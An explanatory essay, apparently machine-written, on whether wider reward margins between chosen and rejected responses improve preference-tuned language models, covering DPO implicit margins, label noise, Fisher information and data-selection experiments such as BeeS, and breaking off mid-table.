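# Does a larger reward margin between chosen and rejected responses improve instruction following and alignment to user intent?

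## What is a reward margin, and who claims that a larger one is better?

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers, usually after supervised fine-tuning has taught it to imitate good ones. Each comparison is stored as a preference pair, which contains a prompt, a chosen response that a person or an AI judge preferred, and a rejected response. Comparisons are popular because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The usual aim is a model that follows instructions and serves user intent, meaning what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, including both stated constraints and anything left unsaid.

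A preference pair records which of two responses was preferred. Many developers also score each response, and the reward margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. People in the field commonly assume that pairs with a larger margin make better training data. They apply that assumption in training recipes in several ways, which rest on different claims.

### One prompt and two answers

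Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give a sample prompt that asks who built the first artificial ice rink. The answer must use three keys (name, location and year) and stay under 487 words. Their sample response meets both requirements, giving John Gamgee as the name, London, England, as the location and 1876 as the year. Suppose a second response tells the history of ice rinks in three paragraphs totaling about 200 words, mentions Gamgee halfway down and leaves out the keys. An annotator would presumably choose the first response and reject the second.

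Now suppose that a reward model gives the keyed answer 2.0 and the essay −1.0, so that the margin is 3.0. (The essay and all the figures for this prompt are invented.) A reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. It learns that number from preference pairs, through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

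P(chosen preferred) = exp(r_chosen) / [exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)] = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a margin of 0.5 gives 0.62, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. The curve is nearly flat after that, so doubling the margin to 6 adds less than five percentage points. Training minimises −log σ(margin) over the pairs, which pushes the score of each chosen response above the score of the rejected one.

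The formula contains only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both rink answers changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that rewards imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The unit, however, depends on the reward model, so a margin of 3 means little unless we know which model produced it. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the same margin threshold to answers for the same 12,193 prompts, using two reward models with identical architecture but different training data. The number of pairs that cleared the threshold was 33,755 under one model and 11,458 under the other.

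### Explicit, implicit and target margins

The 3.0 above is an *explicit margin*. The scores behind it come from a reward model or an annotator, not from the model being trained, so anyone with the scores can compute the margin before training starts.

An *implicit margin* comes from the language model's own probabilities. The idea goes back to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Older pipelines first fit a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's answers, with a penalty for drifting away from a fixed copy of the model. The model in training is the policy, π, and the fixed copy is the reference model, π_ref. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward r, the policy that solves this problem exactly is

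π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y a response, and Z(x) a normalising term. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and a difference is all that Bradley–Terry needs. Putting the rest into the formula yields the DPO loss for a pair with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r:

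L = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. It is positive when training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model and negative when training has made it less probable. For the ice-rink pair, some way into training and with β = 0.1, the numbers might look like this:

| | Keyed answer (chosen) | Essay (rejected) | Margin |
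|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 (explicit) |
| Log-probability, reference model | −20 | −300 | |
| Log-probability, policy | −18 | −303 | |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 (implicit) |

The explicit and implicit margins of the same pair can differ widely. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every implicit margin is zero, however large the explicit one. The DPO loss does not include the explicit margin, so pairs with explicit margins of 3 and 0.1 enter it in the same way, as one chosen and one rejected response. Each pair's weight in the gradient depends on the implicit margin. This weight is σ(−implicit margin), which is 0.50 at the start, 0.38 for the pair in the table, and 0.05 once the implicit margin reaches 3.

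Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that the implicit margin in theory equals the explicit one at the optimum of the original problem. DPO in practice has no such stopping point, because a wider implicit margin always lowers its loss. The two margins can also have opposite signs. One real pair in the paper has an explicit margin of 6.2 and an implicit margin of −5.5. The language model ranked this pair correctly, whereas the reward model gave the higher score to a wrong answer. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found a notably weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins across a widely used dataset.

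A *target margin* is a number γ that the developer subtracts from the margin in the loss, which becomes −log σ(margin − γ). The loss is then small only when the margin is well above γ. If γ = 1 for the rink pair, the value inside σ drops from 0.5 to −0.5 and the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.97, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart almost as if the model still ranked them wrongly. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses a target margin. Its implicit reward also differs from DPO's because it divides the log-probability by the response's length and uses no reference model. A target margin can also be used in the loss of a *reward model*, where the idea first became prominent in language-model training.

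### Three claims

Someone who says that larger margins are better may mean that it is better to keep only the pairs with wide explicit margins from an existing dataset. This is the selection claim. Selecting pairs this way changes which prompts remain, but it doesn't alter any of the responses that are kept.

The construction claim is about making new pairs by sampling several responses to a prompt, scoring them, and pairing two whose scores are far apart. This can change the responses while keeping the same prompts.

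The training claim is that training should increase the language model's own implicit margin, perhaps beyond what the plain loss would produce, for instance by using a target margin. It does not require the explicit margin to be any particular size.

Any of the three claims could hold while the other two fail. If a reward model often mislabels close pairs in a dataset but almost never mislabels distant ones, selecting pairs with large margins would help because it removes wrong labels. Building pairs with the largest possible margin might still not help. A rejected answer to the rink question that repeats "ice rink" two hundred times would give a very large explicit margin, but a competent model would have little to unlearn from it because it hardly ever writes such answers. Increasing the implicit margin could also fail, because that margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus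 that of the rejected one, and it can grow while both rewards fall. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) reports this pattern in DPO training on reasoning tasks, where the margin rose steadily while the implicit reward of the chosen responses fell below zero.

Constructing new response pairs could help even where filtering existing ones does not. Sixteen fresh samples may include a better response than the dataset's chosen one, while filtering leaves the responses unchanged and may discard useful prompts.

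The training claim could hold alone if two keyed answers to the rink question were identical except that one gave the year as 1867. A reward model might separate them by a narrow margin of 0.1, even though the label is correct and the difference matters a great deal to the person who asked. A model could gain from learning to separate these two answers firmly, but a rule that kept or built only wide pairs would exclude them.

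### Where the assumption came from

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models, describes an early and influential use of the margin. Meta's annotators chose between two responses and rated how strongly they preferred the winner: significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The developers turned these ratings into a target margin in the reward model's loss. One version used targets of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings, and another used larger targets of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

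The gains were small. The helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' preferences on 62.5% of test pairs without the margin term, 63.0% with the small targets and 62.9% with the large ones. The large targets raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but lowered it slightly on the closest pairs, from 54.5% to 54.3%. They also pushed the reward scores toward two extremes, and the developers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift. The ablation measured only how well the reward model predicts preferences, so it doesn't show whether a chat model trained with that reward model follows instructions better.

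A year later, Meta removed the term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the removal to diminishing improvements after the data had grown. The same paragraph says that the team still filtered out pairs with similar responses. So one team, in one pipeline, dropped the target margin but kept a form of selection, which suggests that the claims can be separated in practice. Later texts still cover the term. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents Llama 2's loss and names several later methods that use reward differences to train the language model itself, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the margin as a common extension.

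Pairs with wide margins became easy to make once AI judges could score answers in bulk. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) introduced the dataset used in many of the experiments on margins. It has 63,967 instructions, each with four responses from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The difference between two responses' average scores gives an explicit margin, but instruction-following has only a quarter of the weight in that average.

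The responses in UltraFeedback come from other models, so researchers often keep its prompts and sample new responses from the model they want to train. Pairs of these new responses are called on-policy pairs. A common rule for forming a pair is to take the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. Deng and colleagues describe two variants of UltraFeedback built this way, using the highest- and lowest-scored of five samples. The rule maximises the explicit margin for each prompt, whether or not researchers chose it for that reason.

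Khaki and colleagues selected training pairs by their margin. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, scored them, and considered all 120 possible pairs per prompt. They kept a pair if σ(explicit margin/τ) exceeded a threshold η, where τ is a temperature, set to 1 in the main runs. They then trained with DPO. The table below shows the results on 10,300 prompts from a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. The minimum margin in the second column is calculated from η.

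| Threshold η | Minimum explicit margin | Pairs kept | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

All three settings beat the alternatives, including best-against-worst pairing. But the table doesn't show that a stricter threshold is better. The loosest one had the highest win rate and the lowest MT-Bench score. On the other set of prompts, with the same reward model, it came last on both tests. The number of pairs also changes with the margin, so the table doesn't separate the two effects, though the method kept its lead on MT-Bench when Khaki and colleagues cut their data to an average of one pair per prompt. Even the loosest threshold kept only about 5% of the possible pairs, so these runs compared wide margins with wider ones and did not test narrow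 ones.

The statement closest to the general belief is in an appendix to the same paper, which reports a significant correlation between increased reward margins and improved performance. These are implicit margins, measured on held-out pairs during training, and the comparison covers a handful of training methods. A method that taught the model more would probably raise both the margin and performance, so the correlation doesn't establish that larger margins caused the improvement.

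Some later papers state the belief as a principle, and others qualify it. Deng and colleagues refer to a "margin-maximization principle" for choosing data. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) analyses how fast DPO converges and concludes that pairs with large, consistent margins are preferable. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) calls the margin pivotal in reward-model training but describes the best setting as a balance. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) finds that small margins do poorly, but also that the lowest-scored sample is not the best rejected response. *ξ-DPO* (2026) uses a target margin, and the right target depends on how the reward gaps in the dataset are distributed. In their survey of work on selection, Huang and colleagues cite some studies that favour larger explicit margins and others that favour smaller implicit ones.

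### What the tests measure

Khaki and colleagues say that their two tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, measure "instruction following and alignment to user intent". MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. Their version of AlpacaEval used 300 questions, and GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. Both tests rely on GPT-4's judgment of the whole answer.

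Most later work on margins reports AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. The judge favours long answers. One model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. To correct for this, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. Under the same two requests, the length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Arena-Hard also uses an AI judge, with 500 demanding prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models.

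IFEval, the test by Zhou and colleagues that supplied the ice-rink prompt, uses a program instead of a judge to check responses. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. A response must pass as written to count toward strict accuracy, but loose accuracy also counts one that passes after formatting marks or its first or last line are removed. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench among IFEval's successors, which have more varied constraints and harder combinations of them.

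The rink prompt shows how the two sorts of test differ. An AI judge would very likely prefer the keyed answer to the essay, as the annotator did. IFEval's program checks only the 487-word limit, and both answers pass.

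## Why might a larger margin help, and why might it not?

The main argument for wide margins is that when two responses are far apart in quality, the one marked as chosen is more likely to be the better one. The argument for narrow margins is that the model learns little new from an obvious comparison. Both arguments use the Bradley–Terry formula, but not always with the same margin.

### Wide margins and reliable labels

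Suppose that each response has a true reward and that annotators choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the true margin is m, an annotator picks the worse response, and so reverses the label, with probability σ(−m). This is 38% at a margin of 0.5, 27% at 1, 12% at 2 and 5% at 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes from the formula that labels for very similar responses are noisy, and adds that they may be expensive.

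Reversed labels of this sort are not always harmful. Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, and the share of reversed labels helps determine the size of the fitted difference. If 38 of 100 annotators prefer the worse of two similar answers, the best-fitting margin is about 0.5. Without those 38 labels, the fitted margin would be far too large. A reward model can therefore learn from close pairs despite the reversals, though it needs more data to do so.

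In many pipelines, a reward model scores both responses and the higher-scoring one is always labelled as chosen. The DPO loss then treats that label as certain, even when the margin is only 0.5 and the Bradley–Terry model would give the chosen response a 62% chance of being preferred. At a margin of 3 the chance is 95%, so treating the label as certain is nearly right. Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method related to DPO, trains the model towards a probability for each pair in theory. Its practical version uses the ordinary DPO loss, so it keeps only pairs with a large margin, whose probability should be close to one.

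Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out two weaknesses in that step. First, the reward in the theory is a win rate between 0 and 1, so two rewards differ by at most 1 and the probability cannot exceed 0.73 unless someone rescales the reward. Second, the practical version uses a 0–6 rating scale, and a two-point gap on that scale is not a calibrated gap in the theoretical reward. If developers had calibrated rewards, they could train on the probabilities directly and wouldn't need to discard pairs with narrow margins.

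Labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to Bradley–Terry. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives distracted annotators and malicious edits as examples, and models the chance that a label is flipped as depending on the content and on how the two responses relate to each other. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the human labels disagreed with 25% of them in a dataset of dialogues (HH-RLHF) and 20% in a dataset of summaries (TL;DR). Reversing those labels before DPO training helped overall, which suggests that many of them were wrong.

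Still, careful annotators could also produce a disagreement rate of 25%. The Bradley–Terry model gives that rate if every pair has a true margin of 1.1. *RLTHF* also reports that the wrong labels were mixed in with the pairs that are hard to annotate. If that is typical, a margin filter would remove the hardest comparisons along with many errors.

### Shrinkage and inflation

Deng and colleagues give a more formal argument for selecting wide margins. They assume that the reward is linear, r(x,y) = ⟨φ(x,y), ω*⟩. Here φ(x,y) is a list of numerical features of the prompt x and response y, such as a language model's output just before its last layer, and ω* is the true weight on each feature. The true margin is then m = ⟨Δφ, ω*⟩, where Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features.

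The labels, however, come from a distorted margin, m + ζ, where the error ζ might be a human mistake or a flaw in the reward model that did the labelling. The better response is therefore labelled as chosen with probability σ(m + ζ), but the developer fits the weights as if ζ were zero.

Even if the error ζ averages zero, it shrinks the fitted margin, because σ flattens as the margin grows. Suppose the true margin is 2 and ζ is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. The better response wins 95% of the time when ζ is +1 and 73% when it is −1, for an average of 84%. Without the error it would win 88% of the time. A win rate of 84% corresponds to a fitted margin of 1.67 instead of 2. In the extreme case, the error is so much larger than the reward that the labels are effectively random, and the best fit sets every weight to zero. Deng and colleagues call this effect parameter shrinkage.

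Their proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average input. The function σ is concave only for positive inputs, so they assume that ζ is small compared with the margin. The errors must also average zero. If positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely, as in the example, the shrinkage occurs however large the errors are.

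Shrinkage alone may not do much damage. If every margin shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of responses stays the same, but the trained policy stays closer to the reference model. This is because halving the reward in the formula π = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z has the same effect as doubling β. A developer could therefore undo a uniform shrinkage by lowering β, without discarding any data. Noise would be more serious if it changed the relative weights of the features and misordered some responses. The proof shows that scaling ω* down lowers the loss on noisy labels, but it doesn't settle whether noise also changes those relative weights.

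A simpler model of noise gives a similar result. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, suppose that a share ε of labels is flipped at random. The correct labels push the implicit margin z up with force (1−ε)σ(−z), and the flipped ones push it down with force εσ(z). The two balance at

z = log[(1−ε)/ε]

With 5% of labels flipped, the margin settles at 2.9, and with 20% it settles at 1.4. With no flips, the margin keeps growing. Xu and colleagues regard the limit as useful because it regularises training, so they add a little label noise on purpose, whereas Deng and colleagues want to correct the effect.

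Deng and colleagues give two reasons why selecting wide margins would offset the shrinkage. One is that σ is nearly flat at wide margins, so an error of a given size rarely reverses the label. In the example with errors of ±1, a true margin of 0.5 shrinks by 21%, one of 2 by 16% and one of 5 by 9%.

The other reason is labelling error. Developers cannot observe m, so they select pairs by m + ζ, and pairs with a large total tend to have a positive ζ, meaning that the labeller overrated the chosen response or underrated the rejected one. The labels for these pairs look more decisive than they should, which increases the fitted weights. Deng and colleagues make this point and count the resulting *parameter inflation* as a benefit, even though it comes from favouring pairs with these errors.

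Shrinkage and inflation are errors in opposite directions, but they won't necessarily cancel. With clean labels, there would be no outside error to correct. Deng and colleagues add that training needs regularisation or early stopping, because if the weights can rank every selected pair correctly, scaling them up always lowers the loss. Their theory gives a reason to do some selection when labels are noisy. It does not imply that the pairs with the widest margins are best, even though they call the resulting rule "margin maximization".

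### What an uncertain comparison can teach

Statisticians have a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter, called Fisher information. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the problem of choosing which pairs to send to annotators. With the same linear reward as before, one label contributes

Δφ Δφᵀ · p(1−p)

where p is the probability that the first response wins. The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the outcome. It is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.235 at 0.5 and 0.045 at 3, so by this factor alone a label on an evenly matched pair is worth more than five labels on wide ones. Shen and colleagues compare a wide pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

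The other factor, Δφ Δφᵀ, pulls in the opposite direction. Two nearly identical answers have a margin close to 0 and the maximum outcome variance, but comparing them teaches almost nothing because they barely differ. The trade-off is easiest to see with a single feature whose weight is 1. The margin then equals the difference in that feature, and the information about the weight is m² · p(1−p):

| True margin | Outcome variance, p(1−p) | Information about the weight |
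|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

In this case the best margin is about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. That is a fairly wide margin, and a margin of 3 is almost as good.

When responses vary on many features, two of them can differ greatly and still have a small reward margin. For the ice-rink prompt, an answer that uses the three required keys but gets the year wrong might score about the same as an essay that gets the year right but omits the keys. A label on this pair would show how much annotators care about format relative to accuracy, which a comparison between a correct answer with the keys and an incoherent one would not. Shen and colleagues recommend moderate reward differences together with varied features, rather than the smallest margins available.

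The developer's goal also matters. Shen and colleagues discuss one rule that picks the pairs closest to 50–50 and another that picks the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The first is a standard way to find the boundary between two classes. People sometimes use the second when they care more about finding good examples than about an accurate classifier, as a developer looking for high-reward responses may.

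We can also use Fisher information to compare the information argument with the label-noise argument. Suppose that outside causes flip a share ε of the labels on evenly matched pairs and none of the labels on wide ones. The information that an evenly matched pair gives about its own margin then falls from 0.25 to 0.25(1−2ε)². At a flip rate of 29%, this equals 0.045, the value for a clean pair with a margin of 3, and beyond that rate the wide pair is more informative.

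If the flips are spread evenly over all pairs, the result is different. At a rate of 20%, an evenly matched pair drops from 0.25 to 0.09, but a pair with a margin of 3 drops from 0.045 to 0.004. Rare reversals are what distinguish a margin of 3 from a margin of 6, and random flips drown them out. So it isn't enough to know that a dataset is noisy. Noise concentrated in close pairs favours wide margins, while evenly spread noise strengthens the information argument for narrow ones. (These figures assume that the developer knows the flip rate, which is rarely true.)

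### How DPO weights a pair

DPO has its own reason to favour narrow margins. When it trains on a pair, it changes the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(−z) · [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)]

where z is the implicit margin and ∇ marks the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The remaining factor is the weight σ(−z), which is only 0.05 at z = 3 but 0.95 at z = −3, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

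Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) conclude in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* that the model learns more from pairs with small implicit margins. Among pairs that the model ranks correctly, the weight is highest when the margin z is close to 0. They add that the model is then most uncertain about which response should win, so the label is most informative.

However, a pair also gets a large weight when its label is wrong and the model ranks the responses correctly, because z is then negative. A mislabelled pair at z = −3 counts about 20 times as much as a correctly labelled pair at z = 3. Qi and colleagues describe negative margins as undesirable, but their rule selects pairs from the lowest margin upwards, starting with the negative ones. Xu and colleagues show that hard pairs come to dominate training as the model learns the easy ones. If the hard and easy pairs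 push the shared parameters in conflicting directions, the margins on the easy pairs can fall.

The weight in the formula does not depend on the explicit margin, which is the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores, so the formula does not imply that DPO learns more from responses with similar scores. All pairs start with the same weight when training begins from the reference model. Tsai and colleagues note that a wider gap in their own ratings does not change the weight at the first update.

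At that point, pairs differ in the bracket. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a programming task that asks for the largest number in a list. One rejected program returns the minimum, and another returns the maximum, or zero if the maximum is negative. For the list [−3, −1], the correct program returns −1, while the rejected programs return −3 and 0.

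A pass-or-fail test would give both pairs the same explicit margin, and DPO gives both the same initial weight, but the model learns something different from each. Cai and colleagues describe each program by two features, one for choosing the maximum rather than the minimum and one for the mistaken limit at zero. Training against the program that returns the minimum strengthens the model's tendency to choose the maximum. Training against the program with the mistaken limit only discourages that limit, because the chosen and rejected programs both choose the maximum.

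Qi and colleagues usually compute the margin with a different model that has already been through preference training, so they avoid the problem of identical starting margins. But this weakens their gradient argument, because the σ(−z) they calculate is the weight the pair would get in training that other model, while the model they train may start with z = 0 for every pair. Their method therefore also assumes that pairs which are hard for one model after preference training will be useful for training another.

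Another argument for wide margins concerns gradients. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) study how much a model's preferences vary across pairs of its own responses to a prompt. This variance is low for "Are you an AI assistant?", which draws nearly identical answers, and high for "How to hack a computer?", which draws anything from refusals to harmful instructions. They prove an upper bound on the size of a prompt's DPO gradient that is proportional to the cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth halves the bound.

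The bound is weak support for selecting data, though the idea that similar answers leave little to contrast is sensible. Because it is an upper bound, it rules out large gradients when the variance is low, but gradients could still be small when the variance is high. There is also a problem at the first step, when all implicit preferences are exactly 50%. The variance is then zero, so the bound would make the gradient zero, but the formula above shows that with fixed labels it generally isn't. The theorem must therefore need a further condition on how pairs get their labels.

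Guo and colleagues select prompts with an external reward model. A second theorem bounds the gradient using that model's scores, with added terms for the reward model's errors, the policy's drift, and the mismatch between the scores and the policy's implicit rewards. Early in training the mismatch is large because the implicit rewards are near zero and the scores are not, so the bound allows large gradients even for prompts with little variance.

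Researchers can confuse the two margins in published work too. In *Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use DPO to train a model that plans short delivery routes. They worry that gradients will vanish when two sampled routes have similar lengths, so they improve one route with a search procedure and pair it with the original. They argue that the wider gap in length increases the implicit margin and sharpens the gradient.

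Under the DPO loss, a wider gap in route length does not directly raise the implicit margin, and a wider implicit margin would lower the pair's weight. Pairing a route with an improved version could still help, because the improved route is a better example to learn from and may differ from the original in an instructive way. More reliable labels cannot explain a benefit, since a program can measure route length exactly.

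### Two pairs, early and late in training

The pair from the ice-rink prompt had an explicit margin of 3 and, early in training, an implicit margin of 0.5. In a second pair, both answers use the required keys, but one gives the location as "London, England" and the other only as "England". Suppose this pair's explicit margin is 0.5. The table shows both pairs early and late in training. For the reversal and variance figures, we treat the explicit margin as the true one.

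| Pair and stage of training | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Chance of a reversed label | Outcome variance, p(1−p) | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed answer over essay, late | 3 | 3 | 5% | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Keyed answer over essay, early | 3 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.045 | 0.38 |
| Full location over vague one, late | 0.5 | 3 | 38% | 0.235 | 0.05 |
| Full location over vague one, early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 0.235 | 0.38 |

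The label-noise and shrinkage arguments both favour the keyed answer over the essay at both stages. The outcome variance favours the two locations at both stages, although the answers differ so little that the label may carry little information. The DPO weight does not depend on the explicit margin, and it favours both pairs early in training. Qi and colleagues base the information argument on the model's own probabilities, and that version agrees with the DPO weight instead.

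A developer who keeps pairs with wide explicit margins may therefore choose the same pair as one who keeps pairs with narrow implicit margins. Early in training, both would keep the pair with the keyed answer and the essay, because the label is reliable and the model has not yet learned the difference. They would disagree about that pair late in training, when the label is still reliable but the model has little left to learn from it. They would also disagree about the pair with the two locations early in training, when the model has something to learn but the label may be wrong.

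## Does keeping only the widest-margin pairs in a dataset improve the model?

Deng and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind of selection, training models on a few thousand pairs picked in different ways. The pairs with the widest explicit margins beat the same number of random pairs in six of seven comparisons, but beat the full dataset in only four. A method called BeeS, which combines explicit and implicit margins, did better. These results don't show whether the wider margins themselves helped or whether the filters mainly removed wrong labels.

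### How BeeS scores a pair

BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection) takes the dataset's labels as given and measures how far two outside models agree with them. One is Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which supplies an explicit margin. The other is a small language model that Deng and colleagues train with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. Comparing its response probabilities before and after this training gives an implicit margin for every pair in the dataset. A small model is enough because the implicit margins of a 1B and a 3B model were strongly correlated.

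Neither source supplied the original labels, so either margin can be negative. A negative margin means that the source ranks the rejected response higher.

BeeS turns each margin m into a number between 0 and 1:

p = [clip(m, L, U) − L] / (U − L)

The clip function replaces any margin below L with L and any margin above U with U. Deng and colleagues set L at −2 and put U near the top of the distribution, where few pairs remain. They then treat the two numbers as independent evidence that the label is right and combine them:

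P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

The model is trained on the pairs with the highest P. Suppose U is 8 for both sources (an invented value). A pair with margins of 5 and 5 gets p = 0.7 twice, so P = 0.84. A pair with margins of 7 and 0 gets p = 0.9 and p = 0.2, so P = 0.69. If the second margin is −2 instead, its p is 0, so P is 0.

Deng and colleagues describe this as a strict rule that gives low priority to any pair with a low margin from one source. The formula is somewhat more lenient because it adds the log-odds of the two numbers. A pair with margins of 7.9 and 0 gets P = 0.96, higher than the pair with two fives. A low margin from one source rules out a pair only if it is −2 or below. A margin of 0 still counts as evidence against the label, because the neutral point in this example is a margin of 3, where p = 0.5.

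### Results with 2,000 pairs

Deng and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: the TL;DR summaries, the HH dialogues and UltraFeedback. The subsets make up 2–3% of each dataset. GPT-4 judged the resulting models on 400 prompts for TL;DR, 400 for HH and the 805 AlpacaEval prompts for UltraFeedback, which gave these win rates:

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
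|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Widest explicit margin | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Explicit margin near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Most negative explicit margin | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Widest implicit margin | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
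| BeeS | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Selecting pairs by the widest explicit margin raised the TL;DR win rate by about 20 points over random selection. On HH, the win rate was two points lower than with random selection, which is within sampling error for 400 prompts. Deng and colleagues suggest that the reward model was scoring unfamiliar kinds of behaviour in HH. Selecting by implicit margin worked well on HH but poorly on TL;DR. BeeS, which combines the two margins, did well on all three datasets, and on TL;DR it did much better than either margin alone.

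The full dataset is a weak baseline on TL;DR, where even 2,000 random pairs did better. Every run made two passes over its data, so the full set involved about 46 times as much training as a subset. Some of a subset's advantage over the full set may therefore come from training less. The random subset is a fairer baseline because it is the same size as the widest-margin subset.

BeeS also requires more data than the few pairs it selects for training. Someone must first label the whole dataset, and a reward model must score it. The 2,000 pairs used to train the small model are in addition to the selected pairs. The reward model was itself trained on other preference data, so the selection uses information about quality from outside the dataset.

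Keeping the widest-margin pairs can also fail when the margin is measured with the wrong score. Deng and colleagues tried IFD, a score that measures how closely a response is tied to its prompt. They picked the pairs with the largest gap in IFD in favor of the chosen response. The resulting model won 1.75% of comparisons on TL;DR and 11.25% on HH.

### The sign of the margin

On every dataset, training on the pairs with the most negative margins gave worse results than training on randomly selected pairs, for both of the reward margins Deng and colleagues used. These pairs have large margins in absolute terms, but the rejected response has the higher reward. The training loss fell about as fast on them as on the most positive pairs, so the model learned the reversed preferences just as easily. Selecting pairs by the absolute size of the margin would therefore mix the best training data with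 the worst.

The near-zero subsets, which contain pairs with margins between −1 and 1, also did worse than random selection, by 3 to 10 points. If the margins are spread evenly around zero, the reward model scores the rejected response higher in about half of these pairs. It does so in none of the pairs in the widest positive subset. Comparing the two subsets therefore cannot separate the effect of margin width from the effect of labels that are likely to be wrong.

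A more informative test would compare pairs with margins between 0 and 1 to an equal number with margins above, say, 5, so that the outside source agrees with every label in both groups. Deng and colleagues did not run that test. They also removed outliers with extreme margins before picking the widest pairs, so their results don't cover the largest margins.

### Results with 6,000 pairs

The second set of experiments used Llama-3-8B and the harder AlpacaEval 2. Deng and colleagues started from two versions of the model, a base model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions and Meta's own instruction-tuned model. They selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, from the original UltraFeedback and from its on-policy variant, which pairs the instruction-tuned model's best and worst responses as scored by the reward model PairRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

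| Pairs used for training | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct | On-policy variant, base | On-policy variant, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 9.61% | 22.92% | 9.61% | 22.92% |
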